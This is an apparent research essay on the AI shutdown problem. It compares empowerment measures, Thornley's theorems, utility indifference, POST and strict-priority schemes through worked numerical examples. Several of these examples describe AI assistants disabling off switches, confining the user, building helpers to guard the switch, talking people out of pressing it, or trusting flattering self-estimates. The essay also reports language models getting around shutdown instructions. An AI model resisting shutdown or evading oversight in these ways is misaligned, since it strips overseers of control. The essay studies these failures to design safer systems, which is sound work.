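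A reader pointed out to Harms that this change creates another problem. Suppose the woman orders a task and wants to stop it halfway. While carrying out the task, the assistant may do better by preventing her order to stop, because her later power to stop it carries little weight. Harms thought that giving some weight to the near future might help, but he offered the measure as a starting point for further work.

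### Why Harms gave up the measure

In 2025, Harms found a worse fault while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. He added a note to the overview of *CAST* that says, "My attempted formalism failed catastrophically." The formalism subtracts the second term from the first, so an AI can raise the difference either by improving the first or by making the second as bad as possible.

In the second term, the person's action always matches her values, whereas in the first the two usually differ because they are drawn separately. An AI that can tell what she values can exploit this by obeying her whenever her order conflicts with her values and doing something terrible whenever they agree.

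Suppose the assistant in the example could also bring about a ninth outcome, which is worth −100 whatever she wants. It does this whenever her order matches her values, and otherwise it obeys her. In the first term, her order and her values differ seven times out of eight, so the average is about −11.6. In the second term, she always gets the ninth outcome, so the average is −100. Her measured power is the difference, about 88, compared with 0.875 under an obedient assistant. In real life people usually order what they want, so this assistant would nearly always choose the terrible outcome. Harms points out that the AI could easily ruin things by making itself incorrigible and then turning as much of the universe as it could into garbage.

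Dropping the second term would remove this incentive. But whenever her order was ambiguous, the AI would lean toward actions that serve most possible values, such as gathering resources, and might continue until she clarified it. Harms also considered a more elaborate formula but decided to discard the measure, keeping it only as a warning.

The broader proposal doesn't depend on the formula. Harms said from the start that he would rather train an AI on well-chosen examples of corrigible behaviour than on an equation. Potham and Harms list both approaches in their research plan, along with training on human feedback and attempts to provoke incorrigible behaviour. Losing the formula mainly affects the approach in which the AI learns by maximizing a mathematical score for corrigibility.

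Harms has also become less confident that developers could correct a nearly corrigible AI step by step. A small change to a neural network may cause a large change in how corrigible it is. Developers may also remove the signs of a fault and wrongly assume that they have fixed it. Harms still prefers corrigibility to human values as a target, but he told Wiblin that the plan is "extremely dangerous" and that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

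### What she would achieve with another goal

An older proposal keeps human power in general as the objective, but defines a person's power as how well she would achieve her goal, on average, if it were drawn at random from some distribution $G$. An AI that never let her spend her savings would score badly, because she would fail at every goal that costs money.

The definition has an attractive consequence when a person might want to switch the AI off. Suppose $G$ contains 100 equally likely goals, one of which is to have the AI off for good. She attains her goal every time if the AI always obeys her, but only 99% of the time if it refuses to shut down. Obeying doesn't make her other goals harder to attain, because she would press the switch only if she wanted the AI off, and then she wouldn't want anything else it could have provided.

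Heitzig and Potham's metric also measures how well a person would do with each possible goal, yet their AI disables the destroy button. This is because they recalculate her power in every state, including the state in which the AI no longer exists, where her power is low because she might by then have wanted something else. If the AI instead judges its policy once, by whether she attains the goal she started with, a permanent shutdown that she wanted counts as a success.

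An assistant that measures again at each step goes back to refusing shutdown. In the example with eight outcomes, if the assistant obeys every order for ten steps, with a 10% chance of a permanent shutdown order at each step, she attains about 6.9 goals in total. If it refuses only the shutdown orders, she attains 8.75. An AI that judges its policy once avoids this problem, but it has no reason to keep listening if she changes her mind later.

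Accidental presses can also lead the AI to refuse to shut down. If the woman has one of the other 99 goals and presses the switch by accident, a permanent shutdown stops her from achieving that goal. With an accident rate of $e$, honouring the switch beats ignoring it only if $0.01 > 0.99e$, so the AI ignores the switch if the accident rate is above about 1%. If a tenth of the goals in $G$ involved having the AI off, the limit would be about 11%. The hope behind the proposal was that the balance between letting people pursue their goals and protecting them from self-destructive actions would not depend much on the exact choice of $G$, but for the off switch it depends heavily on that choice.

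He also doubted that the hypothetical cases were well defined. If an AI tries to imagine people who value paperclips instead of love, it needs only a little knowledge of evolution to infer that such people are very unlikely to exist. It might conclude that it was in a strange hypothetical world and plan for that. One way to avoid this is to treat the new goal as an intervention, a change imposed from outside that leaves everything before it as it was. But then the AI's best policy may be to wait until the woman's goals "suddenly and inexplicably change" and only then help as much as it can. Such an AI might obey a sudden, unexplained wish to shut it down but not a wish she formed because she had watched it make mistakes.

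In the proposal's defence, these cases may be no stranger than other hypotheticals, because treating someone as an agent involves being able to imagine them pursuing a different goal. The approach also offers a way around the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that chooses its policy by how it would perform across all the goals in $G$ never rules any of them out, so its deference doesn't fade as it learns about the person, provided that someone can specify the hypothetical cases.

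### Influence over the AI's policy

Another measure applies empowerment to the AI itself. It uses the capacity of the channel from the person's policy now to the AI's policy at some later time $n$, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation:

$$\max_{p(\pi^{H})} I(\pi^{H}_t;\, \pi^{AI}_n)$$

The calculation takes the present situation and the AI's current policy as given. If the woman can reliably give her assistant any of $k$ new policies, she has $\log_2 k$ bits of influence over it. If the assistant locks her out or kills her before she can change anything, she has zero bits.

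In the measure's example, a person and an AI choose whether to paint a room red or blue, and the person can reprogram the AI at a terminal. The AI scores zero if it disables the terminal at once or always forces one colour. Manipulation that works whatever the person wants also lowers the score, but persuasion doesn't, because the person could have ignored it.

Maximizing this measure gives the assistant little reason to preserve the off switch. Suppose the person can install any of 1,024 policies in the assistant, one of which makes it do nothing ever again. This gives her 10 bits of influence. If the assistant blocks only that policy, she still has 1,023 others, and her influence falls by about 0.0014 bits. A slight increase in her control elsewhere would make up for the loss. As in the example of the ten lamps in the locked room, the measure counts the changes she could make, regardless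 of which ones she might need.

If the assistant considers only its policy at time $n$, it can accept a permanent shutdown without loss, since doing nothing is one of the policies the person might have chosen. But under this measure it can also resist her until just before $n$ and then adopt the policy she asked for. It could even score well by killing her at the last moment and then changing itself as she had wanted. If it instead added up her influence over many periods, a permanent shutdown would reduce all later terms to zero, and it would again have a reason to refuse.

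The proposal for the measure acknowledges such gaps. It presents the measure as a way to quantify one aspect of corrigibility and warns that a capable AI could not safely maximize it. It also describes another loophole, in which the AI steers people into changing only how it would behave in situations that will never arise. According to the proposal, this loophole would close if people could install any policy they liked.

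### Obedience without exceptions

In the stories by Potham and Harms, the AI accepts a shutdown that may end all later correction. The agent knows that it may be killed, changed or revived while it is off, and that it can't help its principal correct it in the meantime. It shuts down without protest because shutting down quickly is an important part of helping the principal give corrections. When it is told to shut down while painting a car, it asks whether to stop at once or put the paint away first, and cleans up only after the principal agrees. In a longer version of the first story, Harms has the agent spend almost no time thinking about the order, since hesitation might come from a flaw in its reasoning.

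Another of the stories explains why obeying most orders is not enough. An agent told to draw cats concludes that ignoring even one command would disempower its principal, because the principal's commands are part of the power to correct it. This applies even though cat pictures may seem to have no bearing on that power. Under the formal measures, however, the loss is a matter of degree. In the example with eight outcomes, refusing every shutdown order reduced the woman's measured power by only a seventh, and an AI can make up a loss of that size by staying on for longer.

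Even the agent in the stories sometimes refuses an order so that people can still correct it. If it has several principals and all but one tell it to stop listening to that person, it won't do so without everyone's consent, because the excluded person would consider the change a mistake and could no longer correct it. A permanent shutdown also ends each person's power to correct the AI. If two people share an assistant and only one of them wants it shut down permanently, the story about shutdown suggests that it should obey, but the story about the excluded person suggests that it should refuse.

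## The view that shutdown needs a rule of its own

Some researchers think no benefit should count as a reason to refuse an order to shut down, whether it is progress on a task, more options for the person or more power for her to correct the AI later. Carey gave a faulty AI a hard-coded rule to stop in a small game, and the rule produced the whole improvement, which supports this view. It is hard, though, to add such a rule to an AI that otherwise plans for the highest score without giving it new reasons to interfere with its off switch.

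### Three theorems about a shutdown button

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the task as designing an AI that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard.

The first theorem concerns an AI that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The AI will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, and try to cause one if it prefers what happens when somebody does. The proof requires little more than that the AI thinks one step ahead and favors a higher chance of getting what it prefers.

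A designer might therefore want an AI with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows that such neutrality is fragile. Suppose an AI can discover between zero and five facts before either an early or a late shutdown. If it is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and three with a late one, it must prefer four with a late shutdown to three with an early one. It can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of an early outcome with a late one. A useful AI must make fine distinctions between outcomes, so it will usually have a preference about the button too.

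The third theorem is about how much an AI will sacrifice to control the shutdown button. An AI that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step would also give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. A more patient AI will sacrifice more.

To be sure that an AI will leave the shutdown button alone, a designer has to make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley went through the conditions and found none that a useful AI could clearly violate and whose violation would clearly solve the problem.

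### Which conditions an empowerment maximizer meets

An empowerment-maximizing assistant meets nearly all of these conditions. It gives every course of events a total in bits, so its rankings are consistent and it can compare any two courses of events, which Thornley calls Completeness. An option's total does not depend on which other options the assistant has, a condition called Option Set Independence. The assistant also plans ahead, and it cares how it treats the switch only because that affects the person.

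The first theorem assumes that interfering with the button has no side effects. This is roughly true if the assistant talks the woman out of pressing the switch, since she keeps all her options. Disabling the switch takes 0.32 bits per step from her in the ten-step example, so the third theorem applies there. Suppose she is certain to switch the assistant off for good after the first step. If it lets her, she has 3.32 bits for one step and 1 bit for each of the other nine, or about 12.3 in total. If it can disable the switch only by locking her in a bare room for five of the ten steps, she has 0 bits for each of those steps and 3 bits for each of the other five, or 15 in total, so the assistant would lock her in.

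Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the obvious remedy of training the AI to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. The AI may learn to avoid only the methods of blocking the button that its trainers thought of, and could still build a decoy button or get another agent to block the real one. Its dislike may also be too weak to restrain it when it finds an opportunity much larger than any it met in training.

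### Crediting the AI with the power it loses

Harms criticized utility indifference, a method Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. When someone presses the switch, the method adds back the score that the AI loses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 how to modify any given utility function in this way, so a designer could apply the method to empowerment.

In the ten-step example, with a 10% chance of a press after each step, the assistant expected about 25 bits if it kept the switch and 30 if it disabled it. With the credit, a press no longer lowers its score, so it expects 3.32 bits at every step, or 33.2 in total, if it keeps the switch. It therefore keeps the switch however likely a press is and however far ahead it looks. An assistant that overrates its usefulness also keeps the switch, because the same mistake increases the credit. As Thornley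 points out, such an AI violates Option Set Independence, because the value it places on shutting down depends on what else it could have had.

The assistant also expected 33 bits when it was certain that nobody would ever press the switch. A result of Armstrong's, reported in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), explains the match. Making an AI indifferent to an event is equivalent, in a certain sense, to making it behave as if the event will not happen. A compensated AI can forecast shutdown correctly and still do nothing to prepare for it.

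This is a serious flaw for a person who relies on the assistant. Suppose the woman presses the switch with five steps left. If she still knows how the locks work, she has 5 bits and the assistant receives a credit of 11.6. If she has forgotten, she has 0 bits and the credit is 16.6. The assistant's score is 16.6 either way, so it will not spend effort on maintaining her skills.

Harms objected that the same neglect extends to any machines the AI builds. *Human Control* proves that utility indifference secures obedience only under several assumptions. The main assumption is that the best plan if no shutdown order comes would also leave the human vigilant, and leave the AI and any helpers it has built able to stop.

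Compensation also gives the AI no reason to value the switch as a safety device. In a simple version Carey examined, the credit equals what the AI would expect on reaching the point where someone can press the button. The AI then accepts shutdown if avoiding that point would leave it worse off, but not if it can gain more by using the button's parts for something else. The woman's assistant keeps her switch because the switch adds two outcomes to the other eight. If the assistant could use the wiring to open a door to three new outcomes instead, she would have eleven rather than ten, so it would remove the switch.

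Carey suggests setting the credit equal to the value the assistant would expect if it avoided shutdown. Being switched off would then be worth as much to the assistant as having rewired the switch. But whenever the woman did not press the switch, she would have ten outcomes instead of the eleven she would have if the assistant had rewired it, so the assistant would still gain by rewiring.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

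Thornley's own proposal, made in 2025, is to give up Completeness. It is called POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is everything that happens up to the AI's shutdown, and its length is the number of steps it lasts. A POST agent can prefer one trajectory to another only if both end in shutdown at the same step.

Having no preference in this sense is different from being indifferent. Someone who can't choose between becoming a nurse and a carpenter probably still can't if the carpenter's job pays ten dollars more. If she were exactly indifferent, the extra ten dollars would make her choose carpentry. A POST agent still has no preference however much one option is improved, so the second theorem does not apply to it.

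Under the proposal, such an agent would allow shutdown rather than choose at random between allowing and resisting it. Almost any action leaves some chance of shutdown at every step, so the agent can compare two actions separately for each possible shutdown time, first as if shutdown came at step 2, then at step 3, and so on. Resisting shutdown usually does worse in each comparison because it uses up time and resources. The argument also assumes that an agent with no preference between two outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely.

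With some further assumptions, the agent maximizes its expected score while ignoring its own influence on when it is shut down. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save money and plan ahead, but would not hire a bodyguard.

Empowerment suits this proposal well, because a working switch is one of the person's options. Whenever shutdown comes, disabling the switch would reduce the woman's empowerment by 0.32 bits at each step before it. A POST assistant therefore keeps the switch, even with a long horizon and a high chance of a press. If the designer also includes her baseline power after shutdown in the score of each trajectory, the assistant, unlike the compensated one, has a reason to maintain her skills. How much effort it puts into this depends on the weight the designer gives to early shutdowns,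 because the assistant ignores how its actions change their likelihood.

That also makes the agent reckless. In one of the proposal's examples, an AI whose goal is to increase its user's bank balance can earn one dollar honestly or steal two. The chance of shutdown at the next step is 99% if it steals and 1% if it doesn't, and an AI that is still running after that will add another $100. The AI steals, because for any given shutdown time, stealing leaves the balance a dollar higher. An empowerment-maximizing assistant of this kind might copy a neighbour's key to give the woman one more room, even if she would then almost certainly switch it off and lose most of her options. The reply is that she can switch it off, and its developers can then retrain it to count theft as bad. This works for mistakes that people notice and can recover from.

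A POST assistant would still remove the switch to open a door to three new outcomes, because that gives the woman more options no matter when shutdown happens. The proposal treats such cases as accidental and recommends several independent switches, so that the AI is unlikely to block all of them by chance.

A subtler problem, which Soares and colleagues found in earlier proposals, is managing the news. Suppose the woman has gained 2 bits so far, and a coin toss will decide whether the assistant can add 3 more at the last step. After heads it can add nothing, and she will leave it on. After tails it can add the 3 bits, but there is an 80% chance that she switches it off first. Five out of six runs that reach the last step then follow heads, and the average for all runs that reach it is 2.5 bits. If the assistant builds a helper beforehand that guards the switch after tails and cuts the chance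 of shutdown to 20%, more of the runs that reach the last step follow tails, and their average rises to 3.3 bits. The average for runs that she ends early stays at 2 bits. The assistant therefore builds the helper, although it would not resist shutdown itself once it had seen the coin.

Building a helper takes resources, and according to the proposal, this will often be enough to prevent it. When it isn't, the AI will use the method that takes the fewest resources, which people will probably be able to see, because the AI ignores the risk that they will shut it down in response. But this gives no protection if that method happens to be hidden.

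### Deference ranked above everything else

Another repair leaves the AI's objective unchanged but uses it only to choose between equally obedient actions. Benavoli and colleagues explain why a fixed bonus for obeying would not be enough. In the ten-step example, refusing a permanent shutdown after the first step gains 2 bits at each of nine steps, or 18 bits, so a bonus of 20 bits would secure obedience. Over a hundred steps, refusing gains 198 bits, so the same bonus fails. An infinite bonus would make all obedient actions equally good, so the AI could not tell helpful ones from useless ones. Benavoli and colleagues would instead have the AI compare actions first by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and consider the person's other interests only to break ties.

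Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), works out a version with five ranks. From highest to lowest, they are deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and the AI's ordinary task. The person's empowerment would be the ordinary task. In each round the AI gains a point for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and loses a point for acting without approval or switching itself off. The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ keep the ranks apart. For deference the condition is

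$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\,\alpha_5$$

where $B$ is the most that the task can be worth in either direction. The right side is half of the most that the AI could gain on truthfulness, side effects and the task by not waiting. Waiting instead of acting is worth $2\alpha_1$, so it always wins.

Nayebi proves that in a single round this AI always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working, regardless of what each side knows or how often the human makes mistakes. This result covers the games of Garber and colleagues, in which an AI that shared a rational human's goal still bypassed the switch. In Garber and colleagues' example about deleting files, always waiting lowers the average payoff unless the AI can tell the human which code it has.

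The rank for switch access compares the state of the switch with what it would have been if the AI had done nothing in that round, and penalizes a difference in either direction. The AI therefore can't raise its score by adding more ways for people to stop it. However, the formula also penalizes repairing a switch that broke by itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists a tendency to repair safety measures among the things corrigibility requires beyond accepting shutdown.

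Nayebi's AI adds up its discounted scores over many rounds, which can bring back the incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose there are ten rounds with a 10% chance of permanent shutdown after each, no discounting, and no points for deference once the AI is off. An AI that always waits expects about 6.5 points for deference. An AI that disables the switch without approval in the first round loses one point, then gains one in each of the nine later rounds by waiting, for a total of 8. It also incurs a penalty for disabling the switch, but only once, because afterward doing nothing would leave the switch just as broken. That penalty is smaller than one point of deference, so the AI still scores higher than one that always waits.

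Nayebi's theorem for many rounds rules out such cases with a further condition on the weights, which only a very short-sighted AI can meet. The condition requires several safety margins to be larger than $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by $B$. One of these margins is smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the sum is larger than $4\alpha_4$ because the first three weights all exceed the fourth. Therefore

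$$\frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma} < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}$$

An AI that gives the next step less than a ninth of the weight of the present one could do little useful planning. The theorem also allows for errors in what the AI has learned, but with discount factors this low, the theorem's upper bound on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each added round.

A designer could avoid adding up deference over time by applying the ranking separately to each decision. The assistant would then obey every shutdown order it received. But its lowest rank would still reward it for making such an order less likely, and it could do this without violating any higher rank, for example by letting the woman come to depend on it.

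Strict priority also has a problem with uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose top priority is "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They reply that an instruction to shut down is much clearer, and that people can prepare for its consequences. When an aircraft's autopilot switches off, for instance, a qualified pilot is there to take over. This reply is more convincing for obeying a shutdown order than for preserving access to the switch, because many ordinary actions slightly change the chance that the switch will work.

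### Human power as a floor

Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative to maximizing their human power metric. An AI could help its current principal in some other way, such as by learning what they want, and use the metric only to rule out actions that would reduce human power in the long run. An action would be permissible if the power people could expect after it were at least as good as keeping their present power forever.

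For one person, with the simplest settings and $\alpha = -1$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \frac{\gamma^t}{X_t}\right] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,F}$$

Here $X_t$ is the number of goals she can attain at each step after the action, and $F$ is the floor. In Heitzig and Potham's version, $F$ is the number she can attain now.

If the AI is running now, its help counts toward the floor. Suppose the woman can attain ten goals with her assistant on and two with it off, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The limit on the right side is 1. A permanent shutdown raises the left side to 5, so the assistant may not accept a permanent shutdown. Even a one-step pause raises the left side to 1.4, which breaks the rule unless the assistant can make up the loss later.

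Heitzig and Potham warn that a constraint of this kind may be impossible to satisfy, and the example shows how. If there is any chance she will switch the assistant off for good, leaving the switch alone gives a sum above 1. Disabling the switch leaves her with eight goals and gives a sum of 1.25. Unless the assistant can add to her power in some other way, either choice breaks the rule.

The floor could instead be the number of goals she could attain with the assistant off. The limit would then be 5, which permanent shutdown just meets. But the designer must also decide when to measure her power without the assistant. If she later forgets how the locks work and can attain only one goal alone, permanent shutdown gives a sum of 10.

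| Floor | Limit on the sum | Shutdown while she has her skills (sum of 5) | Shutdown after she has lost them (sum of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present power, with the AI on | 1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Her power before the AI arrived | 5 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| What she would have if the AI stopped now | 5, rising to 10 | Allowed | Allowed |

Suppose the assistant must not let the user's power fall below its level before the assistant arrived. This fixed floor gives the assistant a reason to keep her independent, but if it fails, the floor forbids shutdown because she would have less power without the assistant than she had before. If the floor is instead the power she would have if the assistant stopped now, shutdown is always allowed, but the floor falls as her skills fade, so it does nothing to stop her from becoming dependent. A designer could apply the fixed floor to the assistant's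 ordinary actions and exempt orders to shut down, but that exemption would be a separate rule about shutdown.

Any floor low enough to allow shutdown also allows the assistant to disable the switch, because shutdown leaves two goals reachable and disabling the switch leaves eight. The floor removes one reason to refuse shutdown but gives the assistant no reason to obey, so that reason must come from the rest of the objective. If the rest of the objective is to learn what the principal wants, the assistant will defer only while it is unsure what that is.

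### A rule in words

Companies can also write the rule down. Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* of September 2026 requires the company's models to accept shutdown, to put human control above finishing a task, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A written rule does not depend on a measure of the person's power or a forecast of how often she will press the switch, and people outside the company can read it and object to it.

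The weakness of such a rule is that a model has to learn it, and may learn it too narrowly or hold to it too weakly. Thornley has the same doubts about training a model to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Benavoli and colleagues, who would rank a company's standing instructions strictly above a user's requests, cite tests in which language models got around an instruction to allow shutdown. They would prefer to build this ranking into the AI's objective, because learning it from examples of human preferences is unreliable. For instance, if most of the examples show people wanting the system to stay on, and do not record what the person had ordered, the AI will learn to stay on.

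Revising the rule is also risky. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that if an AI learns from people's amendments to its objective, it has an incentive to manipulate those people into removing barriers to a higher score. An assistant that aims to widen people's options would face such a barrier in a rule that it must accept shutdown.

A rule without exceptions would also sometimes do harm, as with the assistant holding up a collapsing ceiling. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* therefore requires an AI to accept shutdown only in specified circumstances. It also drops Thornley's ban on causing shutdown, since an AI might rightly urge people to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

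But someone has to judge whether the circumstances hold. If the assistant judges this and still scores its actions by the woman's options, it will gain by finding exceptions whenever shutdown would take away many of those options. Designers could reduce the need for exceptions by preparing for shutdown, as airlines do by keeping a pilot beside the autopilot. For example, if a steel prop were under the ceiling, the assistant could let go as soon as it was told to shut down.

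## Whether pressing the switch tells the AI anything

A shutdown rule can work even if the AI has no reason of its own to accept a press of the switch. In the off-switch game, the AI has a reason, because the person's decision is evidence about something it doesn't know. In Heitzig and Potham's model of the pause and destroy buttons, the AI learns nothing from a press, because it assumes a press is equally likely whether it is opening doors for the person or locking her in.

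An empowerment maximizer does not have to make this assumption. In Heitzig and Potham's wider framework, people's behaviour can depend on what the AI has done so far, so a designer could make a press of the switch more likely after bad service. That alone would not make the AI defer. It must also be unsure whether it is helping, because an AI that already knows exactly how it has changed a person's options learns nothing from that person's reaction.

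*The Veto Variable* describes two ways an override can have corrective value for an AI. It can give the AI evidence about its goal, or it can correct the AI's errors in pursuing that goal. An empowerment-maximizing assistant has a settled goal, so an override can only correct its errors. The assistant can be wrong about what the woman is able to do, for example by counting a door as open when it has jammed.

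### An assistant that may be faulty

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a sound assistant gives the woman 100 options and a faulty one leaves her with 10. With the assistant off, she has 90. She presses the switch with a chance of 0.9 if the assistant is faulty and 0.05 if it is sound. The assistant can't tell which it is, and puts the chance of a fault at $c$. If it simply counts options, and ignores the small value of the switch as an option in itself, leaving the switch enabled pays if

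$$c \times 0.9 \times 80 > (1-c) \times 0.05 \times 10$$

The left side is the expected number of options she saves by stopping a faulty assistant, and the right side is the expected number she loses by stopping a sound one. The two are equal when $c$ is about 0.7%. This threshold is low because a press is 18 times as likely if the assistant is faulty, and a correct press saves eight times as many options as a mistaken one loses. Pressing the switch therefore saves more options than it loses, on average, if the odds of a fault are better than 1 to 144.

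At a $c$ of 1%, about 85% of presses would be false alarms, but the assistant should still accept them. A press raises the chance of a fault to about 15%. At that chance, she has 86 options on average if the assistant keeps running and 90 if it stops.

If she were equally likely to press in either case, the assistant would have a reason to accept a press only if $c$ were above 11%, and then it would do better to switch itself off without waiting for her. When $c$ is between 0.7% and 11%, it defers only because her decision is evidence about which case holds.

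The result also depends on how the assistant scores options and how useful it is when sound. The table compares the example with an assistant that would give her 90,000 options if sound, 1,000 times as many as she has without it. The last row uses Heitzig and Potham's way of avoiding periods of low power, with $\alpha = -1$.

| What the assistant counts | Break-even $c$, sound assistant gives 100 options | Break-even $c$, sound assistant gives 90,000 |
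|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 0.7% | 98% |
| Bits | 0.27% | 15% |
| Options, avoiding low power | 0.07% | 0.7% |

An assistant that simply counts options and believes it may be enormously useful will disable the switch even if it is almost sure that it is itself faulty. An aversion to low power prevents this. In the two-button model, this aversion made the AI less tolerant of pauses, because pauses were the only periods of low power. Here a faulty AI causes the worst periods of low power, so the aversion makes the AI more inclined to keep the switch. With $\alpha = -1$, the break-even chance of being faulty never rises above about 0.7%, however useful a sound assistant would be.

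The less often a person presses the switch by mistake, the stronger the evidence a press gives that the assistant is flawed. Heitzig and Potham suggest, as an example, that an AI might assume human error rates between 0.1% and 5%. If the woman stopped a sound assistant only 0.1% of the time, the break-even chance in the original example would drop from 0.7% to about 0.014%.

### How the reason to defer disappears

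As $c$ falls to zero, the left side of the condition also falls to zero, while the right side approaches half an option. An assistant therefore disables the switch if it is certain that it has no fault, and also if it puts the chance of a fault at 0.5%.

The assistant's doubt can shrink quickly, because the absence of a press is also evidence. Suppose the assistant starts with a $c$ of 5% and the woman does not press the switch at the first step. That would happen 95% of the time with a sound assistant but only 10% of the time with a faulty one, so $c$ drops to about 0.55%. The drop would be larger if she pressed more reliably when something was wrong. The assistant now has a reason to disable the switch after a single step without a press.

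This is the problem of fully updated deference again, except that the doubt is about the AI's performance rather than the person's wishes. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* notes that an AI acting on its own view of what people want obeys commands only to the extent that they give it information. Likewise, as in the games of Garber and colleagues, the woman's press matters only while she can notice something that the assistant can't, such as the jammed door.

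### Planning for a later failure

Heitzig and Potham suggest two ways to make an AI allow for its own failure. Both add an event to the AI's model of the world without requiring the AI to doubt that it is working properly now.

The first is the assumption, meant to discourage dependence, that the AI may stop working at any step. This assumption also affects the off switch, because an AI that expects to stop working anyway loses less when someone stops it. In the earlier formula for a permanent off switch, a rate $\delta$ of permanent failure has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by $1-\delta$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a failure rate of 2% per step, the assistant in the ten-step example would tolerate a 0.49% chance of a press per step, up from 0.16%. It still learns nothing from a press, but tolerates a higher chance of one because it gives less weight to the distant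 future in which it would have been useful.

In the second, the AI assumes that it may become permanently corrupted and start to minimize human power. The model marks each state as corrupted or not, and reverses the sign of the score when the mark changes. A single calculation can then cover both the AI that raises human power and the corrupted version that lowers it. This method works only with the simplest of Heitzig and Potham's settings for uncertainty.

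This second hedge gives the AI a much stronger reason to keep the switch. Suppose a sound assistant has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted at each step, and a corrupted one leaves the woman with 10 options but can't disable a switch that already works. A press is permanent, the discount factor is 0.99, and the other numbers are the same as before. The table gives her average number of options per step, with later steps discounted.

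| What the assistant does while sound | Her average options |
|---|---|
| Disables the switch for good | 55 |
| Switches itself off at once | 90 |
| Leaves the switch working | 91 |
| Blocks presses now, but leaves the switch to work if it is corrupted | 95 |

Permanently disabling the switch is now the worst choice, because the corrupted version would eventually take over and nobody could stop it. A longer horizon strengthens this reason for keeping the switch, whereas it weakened the case for keeping it in every earlier model of permanent shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.99, leaving the switch working becomes better than disabling it at a corruption rate of about 0.1% per step. With a discount factor of 0.999, the threshold is about 0.012%.

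The last row shows that the hedge leaves out the possibility that the assistant is already faulty. The assistant's model marks it as sound for now, so it does best to resist today's press and accept a later one. If the model is wrong about this, the assistant will resist the press it most needs to accept. A designer might make selective blocking impossible, since a switch that a corrupted assistant can't disable may also be beyond a sound assistant's power to disable. But the sound assistant could still talk the woman out of pressing it.

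This gap would close only if the AI could not see whether it is corrupted. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper includes a version of their model in which the AI sees only part of the world's state and forms beliefs about the rest. If the mark were among the hidden parts, a press would raise the AI's estimate of the probability that it is corrupted. A chance of a new fault at each step would also keep its doubt from falling to zero. In the first example, where the assistant decides afresh at each step, a fault rate of about 0.6% per step would keep $c$ above the break-even value however long she left the switch alone. The designer would set this rate in a layer around the learned model, so a good record would not lower it.

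### Learning which goals are likely

Heitzig and Potham also move toward the uncertainty account in how they treat the person's goals. In the 2025 version, they want the AI to be "rather corrigible", so they have it weight possible goals equally and assume that the person's goals may change at any time. In the 2026 version, they suggest replacing the equal weights with a prior that the AI updates as it learns about the person. A designer could then choose any mixture of a purely empowering agent and an ordinary assistant by adjusting how fast the AI learns and unlearns.

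If the assistant learns its user's goals from what she does, a press of the switch is evidence about what she wants, even if nothing is wrong with the assistant. Suppose she has 100 possible goals, one of which is to have the assistant off. While it runs, she can attain the other 99. When it is off, she can attain that goal and 90% of the others. In a single decision, the assistant does better to stop if the goal of having it off has more than about 9% of the total weight. An assistant that always weights the goals equally gives this one 1%, so it ignores a press. If it starts with equal weights but learns, and she presses with a chance of 0.9 when she wants it off and 0.05 when she doesn't, a press raises the weight to about 15% and the assistant stops.

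Learning can also remove this reason to stop. If quiet use has reduced the weight to 0.1%, a press raises it only to 1.8% and the assistant keeps running. Forgetting would help by pulling the weights back toward equality. But if each quiet step counts as evidence, the assistant would have to forget more than half of what it had learned at every step to keep responding to a press. An assistant that forgets this fast gains little from learning her goals. If it forgets more slowly, it becomes more useful to her but also more likely to treat a later wish to switch it off as a mistake.

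### When the AI's model of itself is too flattering

An assistant can reason correctly from a wrong estimate of $c$. If the true chance of a fault is 5% and the assistant estimates it at 0.5%, it expects to gain about 0.14 options by disabling the switch, but the woman loses about 3.1 on average.

Current AI agents often overestimate their chances of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time, understating their odds of failure about twelvefold. If the assistant in the example understated its odds of being faulty to the same degree, it would disable the switch even when the true chance of a fault was as high as 7.6%.

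*Blind Spots* (2026) found that every model it tested on computer tasks overestimated its chance of success, by 13 to 41 percentage points for three of them. On the harder set of tasks, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judged an action safer and more correct if they believed they had taken it themselves, especially just after producing it. This evidence concerns actions and tasks, and an AI's estimate of its effect on a person's options could be more or less accurate.

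Self-testing may not correct such an error. Suppose the assistant starts with a $c$ of 5% and runs a check that it expects a faulty version to fail half the time. After passing three times, it puts the chance of a fault below 0.7% and disables the switch. But if the check relies on the same faulty map as the rest of its planning, a faulty version would always pass, so the true chance is still 5%.

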